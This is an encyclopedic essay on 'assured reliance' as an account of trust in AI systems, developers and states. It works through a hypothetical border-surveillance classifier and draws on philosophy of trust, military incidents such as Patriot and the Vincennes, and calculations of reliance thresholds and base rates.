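# Trust in AI as assured reliance: systems, organisations and states

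## What assured reliance on AI means and where the idea comes from

Assured reliance is one account of what trust in artificial intelligence (AI) should mean. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, and so to lose something if it does not. Reliance is assured when other people can check the grounds for it, which means that someone has stated what the system, company or state will do, evidence supports the statement, and someone is accountable if it proves false. The idea applies to AI systems, to the companies that build them and to states that fear each other's AI. The phrase comes from a December 2025 policy brief on military AI, though engineers, auditors and arms-control negotiators had used parts of the idea for decades.

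### An AI system at a disputed border

Suppose a company sells state A an AI system that watches the air near a disputed border. The system uses radar and cameras to sort objects into airliners, birds, military aircraft and so on. When it classifies something as a military aircraft heading for the border, it flags the object on an officer's screen, and the officer decides what to do. State B, on the other side, knows that the system exists but little else about it.

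*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) adapts its definition of AI from the OECD: machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AI model is the part that does the inferring. It is a mathematical function whose numerical settings its makers fixed by training it on data, in this case recorded radar tracks. The AI system is the model together with everything that puts it to work, including the radar feed, the threshold above which a score becomes a flag, and the screen. Even with a good model, a system can work badly if, for example, someone sets the threshold so low that false alarms swamp the officer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls judging the whole system from one part an "abstraction error", and locates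 risk in the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices.

An evaluation is a test of a model or system under set conditions, such as replaying ten thousand old radar tracks and counting the mistakes. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and systems of the day; Brundage and colleagues include those up to a year behind the state of the art. A narrow tool such as an aircraft classifier need not be frontier AI, but if the company adds a general-purpose model to write the officer's summaries, the control room may then be using frontier AI.

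State A's officers have to decide how far to act on a flag, so they need to know how often the system mistakes an airliner for a bomber, or misses a bomber, in the weather and traffic of this particular border. The defence ministry has to judge the company, because it did not watch the training and has seen only the tests that the company chose to show. It depends on the company to report results honestly, guard the model against tampering, and give notice before an update changes how the system behaves. State B did not buy the system or sign any agreement, but state A's use of it still puts state B at risk. State B needs to know how state A will act on a flag, including whether a person checks it before fighters take off and whether state A would use a false alarm as a pretext.

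Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The system could have an excellent record so far while the company hides the one test the system failed. Even if the system and the company were both sound, B would still have reason to be afraid, because an accurate system is as useful to an aggressor as to a defender.

### Marijan's formula

Branka Marijan offers a formula that covers all of these relations. In *Trust by Design?*, a brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Marijan (2025) calls for trust to be "operationalized as assured reliance, clear claims, evidence and accountability" at the system, organisational and interstate levels. Operationalising an idea means turning it into something that people can carry out and check.

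Later in the brief, Marijan says such reliance would rest on testable properties, enforceable processes and accountable actors. At the border, a testable property might be the rate of false alarms in fog, which an outsider could measure with access to the system and recorded tracks. An enforceable process might be a rule that no fighter takes off until a second officer has looked at the raw radar, provided that someone can punish a breach. An accountable actor is a commander or a company that has to explain a failure and bear the consequences. Marijan asks that reliance be justified "and demonstrably so", which means that others must be able to check the grounds for it. An officer who has worked with the system for five years may have excellent grounds for relying on it, but State B cannot inspect that experience.

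Marijan then divides trust in military AI in two. Interstate trust is the expectation that other states will use AI responsibly and predictably and will uphold their commitments. System trust is confidence that AI tools are reliable, understandable and in line with legal and ethical constraints. Marijan does not address the philosophical dispute over whether one can trust a machine at all or only rely on it. The formula also names an organisational level, but the brief gives no comparable definition of it and describes it inconsistently. One passage lists system, organisation and governance, while the conclusion replaces organisation with the humans who use the technology. The brief hardly considers that anyone might have to rely on the company that builds the system, which is odd because it describes the evolution of AI as driven largely by industry.

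As a short policy paper, *Trust by Design?* names the parts of the idea without working them out. Marijan does not explain what makes a claim precise enough to test, how much evidence is enough, or who could impose consequences on a state.

### Why the idea came out of the debate on military AI

A UN group of governmental experts has discussed trust in machines for more than a decade in its talks on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, credits the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), among other initiatives, with moving the debate beyond such weapons to military uses of AI in general. Many of those uses keep a human involved but change what the human does. Marijan cites reporting from Gaza that some operators spent roughly 20 seconds on each target that an AI system recommended,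 often only to confirm that the target was male. Israel has not disclosed its procedures, so Marijan leaves open how typical these accounts are. If the accounts are accurate, the operators trusted the recommendations a great deal.

The other danger is that an adversary misinterprets an AI system's mistake. Marijan imagines an autonomous drone that strays out of its zone because of a classification error. The adversary takes the incursion as a sign of a coming attack and responds to that. Neither side intended a confrontation, but the speed of AI leaves less time to find this out. A military account of trust therefore has to include the opponent. RUSI's *Trust in AI*, an earlier paper from a British defence think tank, treats trust as essential "at all levels", by which it means operators, commanders, political leaders and the public, all on the same side.

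Marijan takes the phrase "trust by design" from a framework that Emmanuel Merchán-Cruz and colleagues proposed for industry, and uses it to mean building ethical standards and safeguards into an AI system from development through to use. A related idea, "responsibility by design", is central to GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design*, the report of a global commission that grew out of the REAIM summits.

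Marijan's recommendations are modest. States would report voluntarily on their military AI, perhaps to a UN registry. Any AI that influences the use of force would undergo a "human agency impact assessment", a review of how the tool changes the operator's workload and decisions and of who has authority to abort. States would affirm human control over lethal force, and regional bodies would work out measures for local flashpoints. For instance, neighbours in the Middle East might notify each other when they deploy AI-enabled surveillance along their frontiers, a case very close to the border example. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures because they aim to reduce fear and uncertainty between states.

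Marijan also concedes a major limitation, that trust-by-design frameworks "cannot solve the issues of strategic deception or macropolitical distrust". State A could show State B's inspectors a harmless version of the system and field another. Even if A were candid and B believed everything it said about the system, B might still expect A to attack because of a war thirty years ago.

The politics have not become easier since. At the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, which Marijan had looked ahead to, 35 of the 85 states attending signed its principles, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. The list of signatories in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. More than 60 states had endorsed the previous summit's document, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and neither the United States nor China endorsed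 the new one. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments see the case for restrictions but do not want to bind themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and on 21 November 2026 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. Government experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

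### The older practices behind it

Assured reliance takes its use of claims and evidence from safety engineering. Engineers who automate dangerous machinery have to show that it is safe. They list the hazards, state how the design removes or contains each one, and set out the evidence in a structured argument called an assurance case. The method depends on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which is hard to get for AI because, as Marijan notes, even the creators of AI models may struggle to explain how the models behave.

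The idea of an independent examiner comes from financial audit, and it supplies much of what Marijan's organisational level lacks. Investors cannot go through a company's confidential records, so an auditor does it for them and publishes a conclusion that strangers can rely on. Brundage and colleagues want the same for frontier AI companies, so that outsiders, including people who are strongly sceptical of them, can have "justified confidence" in how these companies develop the technology. They note that AI systems currently face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

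The idea draws partly on arms control, which deals with parties who do not wish each other well. During the Cold War, rivals exchanged data, announced military exercises in advance and let the other side's observers watch, so that a routine manoeuvre would not look like cover for an attack. They did this without first coming to like each other, which makes the precedent useful to states A and B.

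Others had combined some of these practices before 2025. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged from evidence and argument, and wanted outsiders to hold developers to them. They compared this with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it rather than its publicity about safety. The paper also has an appendix on verification and arms control. It cautions that some important claims cannot be verified, and that even when claims can be, agencies with power over developers have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. This caution applies equally to Marijan's formula. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), a set of recommendations from the NTIA,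 a US federal agency, likewise called for holding AI actors accountable for their claims. Marijan mainly adds relations between states to the same formula as the system and the organisation.

### How much people trust AI and how much it deserves

Marijan begins the case for assured reliance by citing a survey finding that 54 per cent of people are wary of trusting AI. The figure comes from a survey by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked 48,340 people in 47 countries how willing they were to trust AI. Forty-six per cent were willing, 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither, so the 54 per cent combines the last two groups.

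This finding is about trust, which is an attitude. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust, and a survey of attitudes cannot measure it. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether AI systems are trustworthy, and 58 per cent of respondents thought so, with more faith in AI's technical ability (65 per cent) than in its safety and ethics (52 per cent), but these answers are also opinions. In Nigeria 79 per cent of respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with 25 per cent in Finland, and the quality of the available tools is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

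Conduct is different again. Two in three of the employees surveyed reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. In the 17 countries with comparable results from 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI had fallen from 52 to 43 per cent, while the share of employees who used it at work had risen from 54 to 67 per cent. Gillespie and colleagues think people had probably learned the tools' limits from experience. If they are right, the fall in trust may have been an improvement, but one would need figures on how well the tools perform to know.

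Calibration is the match between how far someone relies on a thing and how well it performs. In *Developing AI Trust*, written for people who test American military equipment, Razin and Alexander (2024) warn against designing systems to win as much trust as possible. They point out that vendors have an interest in doing this and that the customer bears the consequences of excess trust.

Razin and Alexander's main case closely resembles the invented border example. In the Iraq war of 2003, the American Patriot air-defence system intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The operators had the time and the means to see that these tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagements. According to Razin and Alexander, they did not do so because their training had taught them to trust the system when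 they should have questioned it. Success against missiles was poor evidence of how Patriot would treat friendly aircraft, and the evidence on aircraft came from only a few intercept tests, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many of them with features that had never come up in testing.

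## Whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

The crews who ran the Patriot batteries in 2003 trusted their system too much, in the everyday sense. Many philosophers would say that the crews only relied on it, as a driver relies on brakes, and that only people, or perhaps groups of people, can be objects of trust. The dispute is partly about the word "trust", but it also affects whom state A's officers, its defence ministry and state B can hold to a promise when the border system fails.

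### Betrayal and disappointment

Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that people who trust someone, rather than merely rely on them, depend on that person's goodwill towards them and so leave themselves open to betrayal. Her example of reliance is Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his routine for their sake. Baier first defines trust as accepting vulnerability to ill will that one thinks possible but does not expect.

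Reliance can continue after trust has gone. Baier imagines shoppers who learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food on the local shelves, but who may have nowhere else to buy food. They no longer trust their fellow customers, but they can rely on those customers' fear of the new security guards. Similarly, state B may believe that state A wishes it harm and still count on A's fear of war. Baier does not think hostility always rules out trust, however, since soldiers who lay down their arms and raise a white flag trust the enemy not to fire.

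In 1994 Richard Holton described trust as reliance in which the person who trusts takes a "participant stance". In this stance, people treat each other as responsible for what they do, and so as fit objects of gratitude or resentment. An officer may swear at a frozen screen without seriously resenting it. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for both Baier and Holton, because people rely on things for practical reasons but do not trust for such reasons. If the ministry has no other way to watch the border at night, it has a good reason to rely on the system, but no new reason to think well of the system or the company.

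Katherine Hawley's account of trust leaves out motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that, for Hawley, trust differs from reliance because the trusted party has a commitment. Suppose a worker always brings too much lunch and a colleague comes to rely on the leftovers. If one day there are none, the colleague goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint, because the worker never committed to feeding anyone. By this standard, the ministry could trust a company that has promised to report faults, whatever the company's reasons for keeping the promise. Hawley might have objected to this example, since she doubted that trusting a group differs from relying on it.

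Russell Hardin describes trust as "encapsulated interest" in a passage from his 2002 book, quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records. On his account, one person trusts another because the other wants their relationship to continue, and so has self-interested reasons to take the first person's interests seriously. A company that hopes to sell state A the next version of the system fits this description, but a company that is about to leave the defence business does not.

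### The argument that AI cannot be trusted

Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI ethics, called the group's guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reconstruct the reasoning behind such objections, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To be trustworthy, a party must have the right motives, goodwill, or moral obligations that it honours towards whoever trusts it.
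2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

Reliance needs none of these things, so people can still rely on AI. The argument also implies that neither "trustworthy" nor "untrustworthy" applies to an aircraft classifier. It makes sense to call a swindler untrustworthy because a swindler could have been honest, which a classifier could not. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) makes the same point with a car that will not start. Its owner may be annoyed, but it would be odd to demand an apology from the car. The paper's survey of the field describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", and most of the disagreement is about what that factor is.

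Joanna Bryson makes a more practical version of the argument in *AI & Global Governance* (2018), a post for the United Nations University. Bryson describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing what the other will do. In Bryson's view, nobody can trust AI, because it is a set of techniques for building software and has no human peers. Nobody should need to trust it either, because engineers can build AI for accountability. People can then know how likely a system is to do its task, and can hold the humans behind it to account when it causes damage.

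Bryson rejects the objection that AI is too complex for anyone to be held accountable for it. Banks and governments, Bryson argues, also consist of parts that learn and act on their own, namely people, whose brains are far harder to inspect than any software. Societies have held these institutions accountable for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why. Bryson writes that after each fatal crash of a driverless car, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did. Bryson wants developers to be liable unless they can prove that they took due care. Bryson also opposes making AI systems legal persons, because companies could then shift blame onto something that punishment can't deter.

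The claim that trust requires peers is doubtful, since patients trust surgeons and children trust parents. The claim about accountability is stronger, but it depends on conditions that the border example does not meet. Knowing how likely a system is to perform its task requires tests that resemble its use, and Patriot had no such tests for friendly aircraft. Someone must also have both the records and the power to act on them. Bryson would leave most enforcement to local prosecutors, but if state A shoots down one of state B's airliners because a system wrongly flagged it, the logs and the prosecutors are both in state A, and state B controls neither.

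### Replies that change what trust requires

Some philosophers reject the second premise. Durán and Pozzi list several who credit AI systems with minimal agency or treat them as having commitments. Zanotti and colleagues mention a proposal to weaken the concept of intention enough that artificial systems can have intentions. But if an aircraft classifier has intentions only in this weak sense, they give an officer no protection beyond what its error rate already gives. Zanotti and colleagues themselves accept the premise for current systems and regard machines that are full moral agents as conjecture.

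They reject the first premise instead, arguing that trust in AI and trust between people are separate notions with a common core. In both cases, whoever trusts is vulnerable, and the trusted party must be reliable and meet a further requirement. Between people, that requirement is something like goodwill or obligation, while with AI it consists of ethically important features of how people design and use the system, such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. Such programs have matched or beaten specialists in tests, but some perform much worse on dark skin, which can happen when the training data include too few patients with dark skin.

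The example supports Zanotti and colleagues' view less than they want it to. A program that performs poorly on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and a hospital can test for this. Zanotti and colleagues also ask who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis and how far doctors should act on the program's output. These questions are important, but they concern the duties of doctors, hospitals and manufacturers. The extra element therefore seems to consist of more things to test and more things to ask of people, and it is not clear that it includes a second kind of trust.

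*What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) treats AI as a complex system that is spread through an institution and includes its people, and models trust in it on trust in institutions. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the decision, and publicly provides evidence of both. The account is limited to decisions about whether an individual qualifies for some benefit or harm, so applying it to the border example stretches it a little. Competence there would mean telling bombers from airliners. Responsiveness would mean, for example, that the control room treats a flag differently when the pilot has declared an emergency, which depends more on the officers and their orders than on the model. Public evidence would be the hardest condition to meet, since state A has military reasons to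 keep the system's weaknesses secret.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) start from Hawley's idea of commitment. They hold that all trust in AI is contractual. Users who trust a model believe that it will keep to some explicit or implicit contract in a given context, and accept that they will lose something if it does not. The contract could concern accuracy, privacy or anything else users value.

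They illustrate this with two models that each answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. One answers at random, while the other is usually right on some kinds of case and usually wrong on others, and an explanation shows users which are which. Users of the second model can therefore anticipate when it will be right. An officer who knows that the classifier confuses small jets with fighters in heavy rain, and seldom otherwise, can do the same.

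Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. As Ferrario and Loi restate the definition in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. A polished screen could produce the same trust, but it would be unwarranted. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by giving different groups of users better and worse versions of a system and measuring whether users trust the better versions more. Ferrario and Loi object that causation does not determine how much trust is appropriate. Officers might trust the border system more because it has improved, and still trust it too much.

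A classifier cannot enter into a contract, but Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. The commitment that Hawley's account of trust requires is then the company's. The argument against trusting AI may therefore be sound and still leave plenty of room for trust in those who made the promises.

### Trust in the assistant and trust in its developer

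Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, distinguish trust in an assistant from trust in its developer and argue that users need grounds for both. The researchers work at Google and Google DeepMind, which build such assistants. They say users should ask whether each party is competent and whether it is aligned with them, meaning how well its interests, values or incentives match their own. An assistant might be very good at pursuing the wrong goal, and a highly skilled developer might profit when users depend too much on its product. The company in the border example may likewise build excellent radar software but have a strong incentive to play down a fault until the ministry has signed the next contract.

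Manzini and colleagues accept that it may be a mistake to trust AI on the basis of its supposed inner motives. They still think the word "trust" can apply, because reliability in the philosophers' sense means law-like regularity, which complex learned systems often lack. They argue that uncertain behaviour puts users in the kind of situation that calls for trust. But a rotten bridge is uncertain too, and that is only a reason to rely on it carefully. Manzini and colleagues also report evidence that human-like behaviour leads people to trust machines and may make up for low reliability. This explains why people speak of trusting assistants, but hardly shows that the trust is justified.

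Manzini and colleagues' paper also shows that the phrase "assured reliance" is older than Marijan's brief. They use it for what some philosophers call confidence. A hospital patient cannot know the motives of every doctor and nurse, but can count on professional norms, certificates and laws to constrain how they behave. Manzini and colleagues report the view that people should prefer such guarantees to trust when they cannot judge the other side's motives, especially when interests may conflict. Assured reliance in this sense is an alternative to trust, whereas Marijan proposes that trust should consist of it.

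### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi defend a definition of trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, which requires neither goodwill nor commitment. A physician who begins to use a diagnostic system may check each of its answers against an independent diagnosis. If the physician later acts on the answers without checking them, reliance has become trust. They think this change is desirable when the physician stops checking because of a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and when the system's actual trustworthiness helped to cause that belief.

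One attraction of this view is that researchers can observe monitoring. At the border, they could count how often an officer opens the raw radar before acting on a flag. But the count would be ambiguous, because an officer who never looks may be confident in the system or may have forty flags an hour and no time to check. Zanotti and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether ceasing to monitor is enough to turn reliance into trust. They think the answer depends largely on which account of trust one already holds.

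Ferrario and Loi also consider patients, who depend on a physician and an AI system together. Patients have reason to trust the pair only if the physician does not trust the system completely. The same holds for anyone a false alarm could harm. State B's pilots are safer if state A's officers continue to check the flags, so state B would also want evidence about the officers' caution.

If trust is the absence of checking, defining it as assured reliance seems strange, since more assurance would seem to leave less trust. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of excerpts from her BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill writes, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." Manzini and colleagues likewise say that the more evidence we have, the less we need trust.

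The conflict is partly only apparent, because the person relying on a system does not have to keep checking grounds that others can check. An officer on night duty does not repeat the fog tests, which one laboratory ran and another could run again. The officer can therefore have assured grounds for relying on the system without monitoring it closely. Some uncertainty remains after any amount of checking, because the tests draw on past flights and the next aircraft may be of a kind that nobody tested.

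### Who checks the checkers

The officer in this example depends on the laboratory. O'Neill thinks such dependence never ends. Auditors check accounts, examiners check students and the police investigate crimes, but someone can always ask whether the checkers are trustworthy. Since no guarantee is complete, people have to trust at some point.

Trusting a laboratory instead of a company can still be worthwhile. The laboratory may have nothing to gain from the sale, and a ministry may find it easier to judge a few laboratories than every product on offer. However, the benefit depends on who has to trust the laboratory, since state B has little reason to believe one that state A chose and paid.

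O'Neill's greater worry is that the wrong checks do harm. She was writing about British public services, where governments had introduced targets, league tables and audits to make professionals more accountable. Officials tended to choose indicators that were easy to measure, and institutions responded to them. Schools had reason to pick the examination board with the easier papers, and hospitals to favour the procedures that shortened the waiting list fastest, even if other patients needed treatment more. The border system could have the same problem. If the ministry pays the company more for fewer false alarms, the company can raise the threshold for a flag, and the system will miss more bombers.

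In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), O'Neill adds that a system of accountability should give people reasons to act well and help outsiders decide whom to trust. It can do the first without the second. Doctors, for instance, have to give out consent forms that many patients cannot understand. A signature protects the doctor from liability without giving the patient any better basis for trust. A thousand pages of test results might likewise give a defence minister no better basis for trusting an AI system.

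O'Neill also points out that opinion polls showed trust falling over the decades in which accountability grew. This is her weakest evidence. As she argued in her earlier lectures, polls record what people say, and people who report distrust still drink tap water and ask for operations. The examples of distorted incentives do not depend on polls and are more convincing. Her remedy is "intelligent accountability", in which professionals explain their work to independent judges who have the time and experience to assess it.

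O'Neill wants people to trust only the trustworthy, rather than to trust more for its own sake. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she recalls the savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and says that they had too much trust.

### Autonomous weapons and moral relationships

An aircraft classifier applies the same function to every radar track, so its past errors are a fair guide to future ones if weather and traffic stay similar. Other military systems may be harder to predict. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, distinguish two types of trust. One depends only on judging that a thing is predictable or reliable, and people can have it in any artefact. The other depends on understanding the trusted party's values, beliefs and dispositions.

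Roff and Danks's slides for *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* describe weapons they then expected in the near future. These weapons choose their own targets, recognise changes of context and make plans that go beyond a local goal. They argue that such a weapon will not be predictable enough in war for the first type of trust, so soldiers would need the second.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to assess every system by its error rate. But it does not mean that soldiers would need to trust the weapon in Baier's sense. Knowing its dispositions would help them predict what it will do in a new situation, just as knowing that a would-be poisoner fears the guards helps a shopper predict what the poisoner will do. Baier would still call this reliance, but it would require evidence of how the weapon chooses between goals, which is much harder to test than how often it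 mislabels an aircraft.

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, criticise the reliance view on different grounds. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They argue that certificates, fairness metrics and audits treat trust as a property that engineers can build into a system, when it is a moral relationship that people form over time and may withdraw. Organisations can adopt principles on paper without giving up any power, and people who have lived with surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust a system that meets every standard. Amugongo and colleagues want developers to work with communities over the long term and throughout a system's development.

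Their objection exposes a gap in assured reliance. The ministry and the company decide which claims to test. They might measure false alarms per month without asking the local air ambulance crews, who fly low and fast near the border, which failure they fear most. A claim can be true and well supported but still miss what matters to the people at risk. The proposed remedy also has limits. Amugongo and colleagues illustrate their principles with one case from healthcare and one from education, but these examples don't test whether the principles help people place trust better. The remedy also requires long collaboration, and states A and B are unwilling to work together.

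### What assured reliance keeps and what it gives up

Assured reliance resembles Baier's example of a shop where, after a poisoning, customers rely on guards instead of other people's goodwill. It keeps her point that relying on others makes people vulnerable. Hawley's commitments become claims that someone could show to be false, and the company or the state makes them because the classifier cannot promise anything. Those claims also keep Jacovi and colleagues' requirement for an explicit contract. Much of Hardin's account still applies, except that the company need not value its relationship with state A, as long as it expects a false claim to harm its own interests.

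Assured reliance places responsibility on people, as Bryson does, and aims at trustworthiness that outsiders can recognise, as O'Neill does. It drops Holton's participant stance towards the machine, because nobody needs to be ready to resent a classifier in order to rely on it, although the ministry may well resent the company. It also drops the idea that trust begins where checking stops. Manzini and colleagues' question about alignment is harder to fit into this account, because outsiders can check a company's contracts and how it pays its sales staff but can only infer what its managers care about.

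Goodwill is the largest loss, because it covers situations that nobody foresaw. Baier observed that people who entrust something to others usually leave them some discretion over how to look after it. Suppose an engineer at the company notices that the classifier labels a new regional jet, due to enter service next month, as a bomber. The contract requires the company to report failed tests and planned updates, and this is neither. The company could keep its promises and still wait until the next contract negotiation to tell the ministry, whereas if it cared about the passengers it would call that evening.

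## When reliance is justified

An officer in state A's control room has to decide what to do about each flag while the company decides whether to mention the new regional jet. Relying on a flag is justified when the available evidence supports doing so, given what could be gained if the flag is right and lost if it is wrong. The same flag may therefore justify checking the radar again but not firing a missile.

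### A threshold for relying

Suppose that an officer who acts on a flag gains B if the flag is right and loses C if it is wrong, compared with ignoring it. Let p be the probability, on the officer's evidence, that the flag is right. The expected value of acting is then pB − (1 − p)C, and acting is better than ignoring the flag when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the officer should rely on the flag when

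p > C/(B + C).

If B and C are equal, p must exceed one half. If B is 1 and C is 99, p must exceed 0.99, because a single mistake cancels the gains from 99 correct responses. Looking at the raw radar takes a few seconds, so even a doubtful flag justifies it. Sending up fighters may alarm state B, so it requires a higher p, and firing at something that could be an airliner requires a p very close to 1.

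The rule assumes that the officer has only two options, but often there is also time to check. If a check always exposes a false flag but involves a loss of K, checking first is worth pB − K. This is better than acting at once when K is less than (1 − p)C, the expected loss from a false flag. With B at 1, C at 99 and p at 0.995, the officer is above the threshold, yet that expected loss is still about 0.5, so a check is worthwhile if K is less than about half the gain from a correct response. Ferrario and Loi's unmonitored reliance makes sense only when K is greater than the expected loss from the errors a check would catch.

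The formula does not specify whose losses to include in C. State A's ministry might count only state A's losses from a mistake. If the mistake involves an airliner from state B, the passengers bear most of the loss, and a threshold calculated without their losses is too low.

### Why a headline accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose the company truthfully advertises that its system is right 99 per cent of the time. An officer might take this figure for p, but the two can be far apart. Say the system flags 99 per cent of hostile flights and correctly passes over 99 per cent of harmless ones, and that 1 per cent of the flights near the border are hostile. In 10,000 flights, the results would be:

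| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 198 | 9,802 | 10,000 |

Half of the flags are false, so p for a flag is 0.5. Harmless flights outnumber hostile ones by so much that a 1 per cent error rate among them produces as many flags as the real threats do. The officer has much better grounds for relying on the absence of a flag, which is correct in 9,801 of 9,802 cases. Overall accuracy does not show this difference. A broken system that never flagged anything would also be correct for 99 per cent of these flights.

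Statisticians call the share of flights that are hostile the base rate. If it fell to one flight in 10,000, only about one flag in a hundred would be genuine. If it rose to one in five during a crisis, about 96 per cent would be, even with the same software. At the original base rate, the company could raise p to 0.99 by cutting false flags from one in every 100 harmless flights to about one in 10,000. Tests can supply the error rates, but estimating the base rate requires knowledge of the traffic at this border.

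### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

An officer who has never seen such a table may treat every flag as genuine or start ignoring flags after a week of false alarms. Lee and See (2004) call these errors misuse and disuse in *Trust in Automation*, a review that much later research builds on. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. Disuse occurred in paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers now more often call these errors over-reliance and under-reliance.

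Besides calibration, Lee and See propose two tests of whether trust is appropriate. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. An officer who gives every flag a 50% chance of being genuine may be right on average, but the officer's trust has poor resolution if nearly all flags in clear weather are genuine and nearly all flags in fog are false. Specificity is how much trust attaches to particular functions of a system instead of the whole.

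The Patriot crews' trust in their system in 2003 lacked specificity, because their training led them to trust it with aircraft when it had proved reliable only against missiles. The low base rate of hostile targets also meant that a few errors could make up a large share of engagements. By Razin and Alexander's figures, two of the system's eleven engagements hit a friendly aircraft, or nearly one in five, although two errors among tens of thousands of friendly sorties would look like an excellent record.

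Training was only one cause of the accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe, and add that established practice favoured the automated settings. Operators with better-calibrated trust would still have received faulty identifications and worked under procedures that encouraged them to let the machine proceed.

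Under-reliance can be just as deadly as over-reliance. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement.

The decision to act depends on the consequences of acting wrongly as well as on calibration. An officer who knows that half of the flags are false is perfectly calibrated but still should not fire on one. People sensibly leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds, even if most alarms are false, because leaving is only a minor inconvenience.

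### What makes an estimate of reliability justified

An officer could also reach the right figure by luck. Someone who distrusts computers might guess that half of the flags are false, and at this border they would be correct. But the guess would not be a good reason to ignore a flag, because the officer would have guessed the same about a much better system.

Ferrario's 2023 workshop paper, *Through the Sands of Time*, addresses this problem with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to get things right. On Ferrario's account, a degree of confidence in an AI system's trustworthiness is justified if and only if it results from an assessment process that usually produces confidence matching the system's actual trustworthiness. Counting how many of last month's flags turned out to be genuine is such a process, provided the records are sound and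 the traffic has not changed.

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, argue that users commonly judge a system by surface cues and mental short-cuts. They cite a survey of 2,500 people in which people judging whether to believe a website mentioned its look more often than any other cue. On the reliabilist view, confidence based on such cues is unjustified even when the system happens to be good. Liao and Sundar recommend cues that take the maker substantial effort or resources to provide, since these are harder to fake.

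Ferrario's account has a difficulty. Developers measure a system's actual trustworthiness while they design it, but after deployment it is generally unknown. To show that an assessment process is reliable, someone would have to compare its results with that unknown trustworthiness. The ministry could partly test a laboratory's reliability by giving it several classifiers with planted faults and seeing whether it finds them. This would show only how well the laboratory detects the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

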